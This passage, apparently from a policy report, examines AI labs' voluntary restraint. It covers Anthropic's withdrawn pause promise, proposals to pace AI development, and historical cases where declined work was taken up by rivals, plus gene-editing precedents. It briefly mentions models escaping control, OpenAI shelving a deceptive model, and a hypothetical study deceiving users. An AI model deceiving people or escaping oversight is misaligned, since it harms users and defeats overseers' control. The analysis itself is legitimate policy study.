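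OpenAI's clause may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company responded with stronger safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

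### Whether one lab's pause is pointless

Anthropic's case for giving up the old promise rests on three premises:

1. If a careful lab pauses, its rivals will go ahead anyway, with weaker safeguards.
2. The total risk will therefore not fall.
3. The careful lab will meanwhile lose its influence over how AI develops.

If all three are true, a lab that pauses alone achieves nothing and gives up a good deal.

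Anthropic offers the first premise as a forecast. In both the February and July versions of the policy, it says the situation described "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. The company gave up a promise in order to prepare for a future problem, and could have kept the promise until a rival actually behaved that way. One reason not to wait is that changing the policy mid-race would look even more like an excuse. Another is that companies plan their spending years ahead.

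Events since then have been mixed. In August, OpenAI paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its competitors did not stop. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September and two more models in November, but it also held back some of its research by postponing the training of its next model. Neither company clearly fits the description of a developer racing ahead without strong safeguards. The premise may be truer of other labs, and cases where someone declined a particular piece of work test it more directly.

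Whether the second premise holds depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so if one capable model is badly protected, withdrawing a well-protected one makes little difference. But one lab can reduce the risk of accidents by stopping. If three labs each run a model with an independent 2% chance a year of escaping control and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6%. If one lab stops, it falls to about 4%, even if the other two continue. One lab's restraint also reduced the danger in Gan's model.

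Ethics review deals with both harm to the people studied and harm from later use of the findings. If a company refuses to run the hypothetical persuasion study, a rival may discover the same method, and the harm from its later use will be much the same. But the refusal still spares the two million users the company would have deceived, unless the rival runs its own study on the same people.

A further problem with the second premise is that every lab can rely on it at once. Suppose three labs each offer a poorly protected model, and any one of them would be enough for an attacker. Each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, even though the attacker would have nothing to use if all three withdrew theirs. Anthropic recognizes this problem, which is why it recommends rules for the whole industry. The problem is also a good reason to require labs to publish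 such arguments when they use them, as Anthropic's policy does, because a regulator who saw the same excuse in three reports would know where to intervene.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because a lab's influence is hard to measure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives the best account of how that influence works. It describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices spread to others through the job market. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The effect is stronger for the leading company, but Amodei adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind, so a company that paused would lose at most part of its influence.

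Anthropic's history also suggests that a company can keep its influence after a delay of some months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical piece, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that by Amodei's account this probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by November the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, with quarterly revenue about 12 times that of a year earlier. It might have done even better without the delay. An indefinite pause would be different, particularly for a company with $70.7 billion in bills, mostly for computing, due in the year to September 2027.

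Even where the premises hold, a pause can do some good. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed its next model and used the time to move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. As a result, its model weights are presumably harder to steal, whether or not competitors slow down.

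The argument is therefore strongest against a long pause by one lab over a risk of misuse when a reckless rival is close behind. It is a weak reason to skip a short delay or a safeguard against accidents in the lab's own systems. Anthropic's old promise covered all of these cases, and the company withdrew it for all of them.

### The charge of a broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because it had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind cannot easily get those two years back. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic is, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.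 The list also includes a remark from the company that "you can't do safety from second place".

In its defence, Anthropic says that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and it published the change, with its reasons, on the day it took effect. It also argues that a promise it might have to abandon under pressure is worth less than goals it can meet. Amodei answered Calvin by listing actions that had disadvantaged the company, including the delay of Mythos, very strict filters on biology questions, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and a dispute with the US defence department.

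Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly. But they are evidence about the company's intentions, and Calvin's complaint was about its commitments. People want a commitment because they can't be sure what a company, or its next chief executive, will intend in three years. Still, an old promise that the company would not have kept protected nobody, and it may have led outsiders to worry less than they should have.

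Whether this counts as erosion depends on how much weight one gives the company's explanation. Anthropic weakened a rule and named competition as the reason, which is very direct evidence of erosion. But it did not cite any particular move by a rival, and it added reports and outside reviews. Anthropic probably removed the strongest part of the policy more out of fear of competition than in response to competition itself.

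### Calls for everyone to slow down

If restraint by one lab achieves too little, the obvious remedy is for all labs to slow down together. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down more than a slowdown on any particular date.

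Amodei went further in September, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His plan had three steps. Companies would bring in outside evaluators with access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the call.

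Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October filing for its share sale to mean that the remaining steps have to happen across the industry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI, the process that the September essay proposed slowing.

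On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and said it might lengthen it. The company recommends a wait four to six times as long if every lab has to observe it, which gives a rough idea of how much its rivals' freedom matters to it. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

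Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that the company decides when its own safety work is good enough. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic also decides what qualifies. The objection is strong but not conclusive. As Tech Trenches concedes, in its October filing Anthropic had already told investors about a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. METR also now has evaluators working with the company who could in principle check the dates. But Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have not given evaluators the full access the labs promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

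OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company wants limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. Before crossing each threshold, developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate, starting with their ability to monitor what a model does. OpenAI wants common thresholds so that careful firms are not commercially worse off. It says it would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of it.

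In these proposals, as in Appendix A, each lab offers to do more if the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such offers can work if the labs believe one another and can see what the others are doing. The labs have now made most of the statements they could make, but they lack a way to check on one another, so the evaluators' access matters more than the wording of the essays.

Neither company proposes to stop. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are very large, and it can be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out, and wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. If the answer is no, something other than competition is keeping Anthropic from pausing.

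### Whether common rules would protect the largest labs

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable because the companies asking for rules are the ones ahead, and obeying a rule doesn't cost smaller companies proportionally less. If reports and audits cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on them, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%.

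Anthropic and OpenAI have anticipated the objection that common rules would cost smaller developers too much. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic says that whoever decides which developers must submit safety arguments should try to spare smaller ones, and OpenAI says that common rules must not give any company a monopoly. California's law already exempts smaller developers from its main duties. Such exemptions answer most of the objection, but they leave a gap if a small company builds something dangerous.

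A waiting period might hurt the leading labs. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test and required 75 days, the leading lab would have to wait each time it moved ahead, while a lab two months behind could use its own new models in research immediately and would gradually catch up. A company that wanted regulation only to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule. Licensing would favour incumbents far more, because a newcomer would need permission before it had any revenue to pay for the application. The charge of regulatory capture therefore has to be judged separately for each rule, and neither Amodei's outline nor OpenAI's principles are yet detailed enough to do that.

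## Whether work that one group declines is done by another

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because it expected its rivals to go ahead anyway. Several AI developers have already held work back, which gives some evidence of what rivals do. The useful questions in each case are who held back and why, who did the work next, how long they took, what safeguards they used, and what became of the first group. Executives or research teams made most of these decisions without an ethics committee, but the cases are still a fair test of whether others do the declined work, because a rival can take it up no matter who inside the first company declined it.

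### GPT-2 and its copies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to produce disinformation, so it published only a paper, some of the code and the smallest of four versions, and planned to release the rest in stages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews, traces what other researchers did in the following months.

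Grover, the first closely similar project, appeared in late May. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it as a family of models that wrote fake news, along with software to detect it. They published the training code but sent the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. The lead author vetted them by searching for their names on Google.

In August two graduate students at Brown University put a copy of the full-size GPT-2 online for anyone to download. Salesforce, a business software company, released a slightly larger model in September. Its researchers asked users not to promote violence or hatred with it, and acknowledged that the request had no legal force. OpenAI released the original full-size model in November, and one of its staff told Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision.

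Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed malicious users by about 4 to 7 months. OpenAI reported in November that the disinformation it feared had not appeared. This could be because the delay helped or because the model was never very dangerous, and it is impossible to tell which from this episode.

OpenAI had itself made copying fairly easy. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who tried it, thought the published code was about 80% of what he needed. The other obstacle was the cost of computing, much of which Google covered. The Brown students used about $500,000 of free computing time on Google's machines. They said they wasted most of it, and one of them thought a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000.

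Google had a commercial motive for its generosity, since it was competing with NVIDIA to sell computing power and a cheap copy of OpenAI's model was good advertising. Google makes its own AI chips, and for a while they were much easier to use than NVIDIA's for a model like GPT-2. According to one of the students, Google wanted research papers that showed this, but asked the students to release their model quietly. Mathematical models of AI races leave out competition between sellers of computing power.

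Some groups did hold back. In June, Leahy announced that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2 and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. The next day, OpenAI's head of policy told him on a call how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards releasing it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 was probably fairly harmless, but that labs needed to be able to take their time over a release without somebody else releasing a copy first. Leahy agreed and kept his model private. It was much worse than the original, so withholding it probably prevented little harm.

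Hugging Face, an AI company committed to open research, promised not to release a larger version of GPT-2 until OpenAI did. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published only the code, a decision that an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Neither the Brown students nor Salesforce discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team. The students had emailed some of OpenAI's GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no reply, so OpenAI missed a chance for the kind of conversation that had worked with Leahy.

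### Face search and image generators

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said the company had built technology to identify people from a photo of their face and had decided not to release it. Facebook later built an app that let employees identify colleagues by pointing a phone at them, and never released that either. Both companies had enormous numbers of photos and already faced criticism over privacy.

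Clearview AI, a start-up founded in 2017, built a face search engine from billions of photographs that it copied from Facebook and other websites without permission. More than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it by January 2020, when the *New York Times* exposed the business. Clearview had few safeguards at first, and most of the later ones came from outside the company. A 2022 legal settlement barred it from selling access to most private companies in the United States, and European regulators fined it tens of millions of euros.

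The gap was six to eight years, depending on whether one counts to Clearview's founding or to its first sales to the police. Google's refusal doesn't explain all of it, because face recognition was much less accurate in 2011 and improved sharply around 2014, when researchers applied deep learning to it. Counting from then, the delay was three to five years, which is still surprisingly long for a product that needed only public photographs and published methods. The refusals by Google and Facebook may have made face search look disreputable to investors and engineers, or its legal risks may have been obvious enough to deter them anyway.

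Image generators followed much faster. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022 and admitted people gradually from a waiting list. Google described a similar model, Imagen, in May and gave the public no access, citing harmful material in the training data and the risk of misuse. On 22 August the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. The licence prohibited various harmful uses, and the software included a filter for sexual images. But people could run the model on their own computers and switch the filter off. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly available models to make sexual images of children.

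The release of Stable Diffusion is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks. The model grew out of a method that researchers in Munich and their colleagues had published in December 2021, months before OpenAI and Google announced their models. It would probably have appeared at about the same time even if both companies had released their models in full. Their caution kept two more image generators from abusers for a while, but it did not cause Stable Diffusion's release and could not have prevented it.

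OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022, five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. The timing suggests that competition weakened OpenAI's restraint, but OpenAI credited better safety systems and did not mention its competitor.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. Google worked on it, but in 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition in protest, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work. Press reports named Palantir as the successor by December 2019, about nine months after Google's contract ended. Other contractors were already working on Maven, so the military may never have been without a supplier. The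 Next Web adds that Google's contract was worth a few million dollars, while Palantir's "Maven investment" has since grown to $13 billion.

Google also promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It withdrew that pledge in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although nearly 600 employees had signed a letter opposing the deal. Google's withdrawal from Maven had led to Palantir taking over the work, whereas in these later decisions Google loosened its own limits.

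Google employees had less influence the second time. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Management could also argue, as it could not in 2018, that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

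### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company whose models US agencies used for classified work. In early 2026 it insisted that its contract with the Pentagon rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude and called the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for businesses tied to hostile countries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

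A rival signed within a day, but removing Claude took about seven months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Michael also said that Maven, by then a large intelligence platform run by Palantir, had switched "months ago". In MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC's sources contradict him, describing Claude as embedded in Maven and still in use in late September, including in military operations against Iran. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Claude.

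Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact. Sankar was speaking as a military contractor, as Belfiore (2026) notes in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how painful it can be to remove a model once it is integrated. A supplier that is hard to replace can therefore cause disruption for a while by refusing work, but probably only once. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now wants several.

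The replacements came with weaker or less certain limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" but forbids using OpenAI's AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. In early March it added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data the government buys. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of these protections, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about mass surveillance "misleading at best".

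Google's April deal seems looser still. It says Gemini "should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

Anthropic's refusal drew attention to the two disputed uses and may have improved OpenAI's contract. After customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google signed two months later with much less public scrutiny.

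It is also unclear whether anyone has done the work Anthropic refused. The work that moved to its rivals was largely intelligence analysis, which Anthropic had been willing to support. None of these reports shows the Pentagon using another company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, though outsiders would be unlikely to find out about such use on classified networks.

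The government labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a California court struck down one in August as retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). On 20 November the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

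In September, a US federal court ruled that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority, who had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but held that the label depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They counted the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude against the company. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat a supplier's voluntary safeguards as a legal reason to exclude it.

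### The five cases side by side

| Who held back, and why | Who did the work next | Months later | Safeguards on the replacement | What became of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019: disinformation | Brown University students, then Salesforce | 4 to 7 | Requests without legal force | Released the full model after nine months |
| Google and Facebook, face search, from 2011: privacy | Clearview AI | About 70 to 95 | Few until lawsuits and fines | Both prospered without it |
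| OpenAI and Google, image generators, 2022: misuse | Stability AI and partners | 3 to 5 | A licence and a removable filter | OpenAI opened access to everyone that September, and Google released its own generators later |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018: staff opposition to military use | Palantir, among others | At most 18, perhaps 0 | Not public | Dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 and took classified work in 2026 |
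| Anthropic, military uses, 2026: surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI, xAI and Google | 0 to sign a rival, about 7 to remove Claude | Contract terms of varying strength | Lost its Pentagon work and is still in court |

In every case, someone else eventually did most or all of the work. The delay ranged from none to several years, and seems to have depended on how many others were able and willing to do it. The Pentagon could choose among several suppliers with models ready to use. GPT-2's imitators had a published method and a sponsor. Clearview's product required neither rare skill nor a large budget, but for years hardly anyone who could build one like it was willing to.

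Holding back did not ruin any of these companies, but it often didn't last. OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-2 in stages, whereas Google reversed a public pledge when it returned to military work.

### Refusals that nobody hears about

These five cases are well known largely because another group did the work. Journalists can write about the resulting product and find the company that turned the project down. If nobody takes up a declined project, the only record of the decision may be an email inside the company that made it.

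Rivals can seem to take up declined work more often than they do if the press is more likely to learn of those cases. Suppose, for example, that companies decline 100 projects and rivals take up 50 of them. If the press learns of 60% of the projects that rivals took up but only 10% of the others, it will know of 35 projects, 30 of which rivals took up. Rivals will then seem to take up 86% of declined projects, although the true figure is 50%.

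Companies sometimes conceal a refusal even when the reason for it would reflect well on them. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice. Google submitted a successful proposal but withdrew on 11 February, officially because of a lack of "resourcing". Bloomberg found records that linked the decision to an internal ethics review (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026), which the public learned about only eleven weeks after the withdrawal. It is the only ethics review known to have preceded a refusal in any of these military cases.

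Other companies remained in the contest after Google withdrew. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project together, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's partners included its technology in their bids, but only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. These companies had entered before Google left, so its decision didn't bring them in. Google's withdrawal could have delayed the technology only if its entry had been well ahead of the others.

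GPT-3 is a better example of a long delay. OpenAI described this model, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, in May 2020 and let people use it only through OpenAI's servers. Leahy had changed his mind about open release by then and helped to found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build a free equivalent. But a model of the same size that anyone could download, BLOOM, didn't appear until July 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3. Training at that scale was too expensive for students with some free computing time. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, so it also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, but the delay would have been much the same if caution had been its only motive.

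Sometimes the company that declined the work later resumes it, as Axon did about six years after agreeing to leave face recognition off its police cameras. In other cases, nobody can tell what followed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a deceptive model, and only a comparison of unpublished test results could show whether a rival has since released one as deceptive.

The record also misses some cases in which another group does the declined work. A military laboratory or a company's product team can do it in secret, and other groups have had little time to take up work that was declined recently. These gaps make substitution look rarer than it is, though probably not by enough to cancel the opposite effect of the refusals missing from the record. A fair count would need to start with a list of declined projects compiled before their outcomes were known, and follow each project for the same number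 of years.

### Why AI research moved to companies

If selection favoured groups without ethics review, research should shift towards them, and AI research has moved a long way from universities to companies. In 2022 industry produced 32 significant AI models and universities three, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023). In the index's 2025 edition, industry's share of notable models was about 60% for 2023 and nearly 90% for 2024. That jump partly reflects which models the compilers consider notable, but companies clearly build most of them.

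Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also found that in 2021 the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average university model.

Companies have taken over the most expensive part of AI research, but universities have kept a much larger share of published research. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, 54% of papers had only university authors, 8% had only industry authors and 38% had both, according to figures that Shevlane cites.

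Money and computing power explain the move of AI research to industry better than ethics review does. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told Times Higher Education that the energy for one round of training a large language model could cost several million dollars, and asked how many universities could afford it. The timing also supports this explanation. The Common Rule was already about two decades old when the move sped up in the 2010s, as larger models trained on more data began to give much better results. Most of the work that moved involved no human subjects, so university committees had little power to delay it. Even for studies with people, researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues rated lack of funding a much greater obstacle than ethics compliance.

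Ethics review could still have pushed some research on people, such as experiments on social media users, into companies. But companies also own the platforms and the data, so experiments there don't show that anyone was avoiding review.

Comparing kinds of research would help separate these causes. If ethics review drove researchers out of universities, studies with human participants should have moved to companies faster than equally cheap studies without them. If the need for computing power did, the training of large models should have moved first, and small studies, with or without human participants, should mostly have stayed in universities.

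Another test could use the Common Rule's exemption for benign behavioral interventions, which took effect only in January 2019. If review had been a serious burden, universities' share of that kind of research should have grown afterwards, compared with their share of research that still needs full review. A similar test could compare applicants who narrowly won free computing time from programmes for university researchers with those who narrowly missed out. If the winners were much less likely to leave for industry, access to computing power would be a large part of why researchers leave. Asking researchers why they left would be easier, but they may prefer to cite better equipment than a higher salary or frustration with a review committee.

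Among companies, Anthropic's dispute is a direct but narrow test of whether competition selects against those that set limits. One very large customer replaced it with rivals that accepted fewer limits. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has confirmed. But it still attracted investors. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Google, which accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, is investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, The Next Web reports.

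Anthropic might have been worth even more with the Pentagon's business. Most of its customers have no use for autonomous weapons, so refusing to allow them loses the company little other business. A reviewer who rejected a feature that ordinary customers wanted would put a company at more risk of losing out to competitors.

### What company researchers do not publish

As research moves to companies, their choice of topics affects what everyone else can learn. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to help pick out the papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject, and found 383 from the companies and 795 from the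 universities. In much of the analysis, they credited each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so that it did not get full credit for a paper with dozens of outside co-authors.

Safety and reliability research made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' generative AI papers than of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. But the companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended. Research on ethics and bias had come to depend on academics.

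Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for topics that matter once people are using a product, including persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and legal liabilities such as copyright violations. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these topics. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to publish findings that could hurt sales, attract regulators or help somebody sue.

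That is plausible, but if commercial incentives were the whole explanation, the figure for universities should have been much higher than 6%. Academics may be held back by lack of access, since only the companies have records of how people use their chatbots and what goes wrong. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words, and no study of publications can detect unpublished company research. A company that had measured how persuasive its chatbot is with lonely customers, but hadn't published the results, could appear in these figures as having ignored the question.

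Companies that aren't bound by ethics review may not run, or may not publish, studies that a committee would have approved. This differs from the usual worry that they will run experiments a committee would have stopped. Ethics review can't correct it, because a committee considers only the projects researchers bring to it. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI products, probably with some legal protection for the companies that provide it. In the hypothetical persuasion study, that access would let a university team measure the effect of the company's chatbot on its two million users without running another experiment on them.

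## How voluntary restraint fared in genetics, chemicals and nuclear power

Most companies' decisions to decline AI work are too recent to judge. Genetics, the chemical industry and nuclear power have longer records. In each field, people who faced competition promised to restrain themselves, and in some cases researchers have measured what happened next.

### Gene splicing and the companies outside the rules

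In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into them. Nobody could enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have ignored it. Complying was fairly easy because the pause lasted only about seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and nobody had a product to sell.

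In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. For each type of experiment, they specified how secure the laboratory had to be and how much the bacteria had to be weakened so that they could not survive outside it. Universities had to set up biosafety committees, which did a kind of ethics review that covered only the hazards of the organisms. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their grants. This penalty did not apply to companies, which had no grants, and bills in Congress to extend the guidelines to them failed.

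Companies generally said they followed the guidelines anyway, and many voluntarily submitted their projects to NIH. But NIH did not inspect their laboratories, so nobody knows how closely they complied.

Companies had several reasons to comply with the NIH guidelines. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made them binding on every laboratory in the city, including commercial ones, and New York and Maryland passed state laws. A company that ignored the recognised safety standard would have had a weak defence in court if a worker or neighbour fell ill. Executives could also see that a scandal might revive the bills in Congress. Compliance soon became easier, too, because NIH repeatedly relaxed the guidelines as experiments produced no sign of harm.

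*Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, credits self-policing with sparing the country a chaotic patchwork of local laws. Most places did not pass such laws, but the few that were passed may partly explain why companies complied. The entry adds that later rules from the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the private sector comply. Companies' compliance was therefore purely voluntary for only some years before it became a legal requirement.

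The guidelines still affected who won the race to make human insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team took its work to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England, because the guidelines demanded the highest level of containment for its attempt to put the human insulin gene into bacteria. The experiment failed. Genentech, a start-up founded two years earlier, succeeded that year with its academic partners by building the gene from chemicals, a method that the guidelines treated far more leniently. Genentech avoided the strictest rules without breaking any, but binding rules did slow the Harvard team and favour Genentech's method.

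Researchers also break binding rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was in the same race, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. No comparable violation by a company is known from those years, though outsiders were much less likely to hear of one.

### The edited babies

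Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. A child born from an edited early embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. Scientists could go on editing embryos in the laboratory.

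Voluntary restraint did not stop He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Chinese investigators found that he had forged the ethics approval. Several scientists in the United States had known something of his plans, and some had privately advised him to stop, but they had not raised the alarm publicly.

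In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. China had guidance against implanting edited embryos, but no law specifically made it a crime, so prosecutors relied on the law against practising medicine without a licence. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime.

No one is publicly known to have followed He Jiankui in creating babies from edited embryos. Denis Rebrikov, a biologist in Moscow, announced in 2019 that he wanted to, but Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature. Dozens of countries forbid the procedure, and since 2015 Congress has barred American regulators from considering applications for trials. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, raised money to research embryo editing but said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless the research showed it was safe.

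Scientific consensus did not stop He Jiankui from editing human embryos, though his prison sentence may have helped deter others. Others also had little to gain by following him, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by having a clinic test their embryos, and few need editing. AI companies face a harder test of restraint because persuasive chatbots have many customers. The count of known cases is also a minimum. He's experiment became public because a journalist found his trial registration and He wanted to be famous for it, but a discreet clinic could avoid both registration and publicity.

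### Members and non-members in the chemical industry

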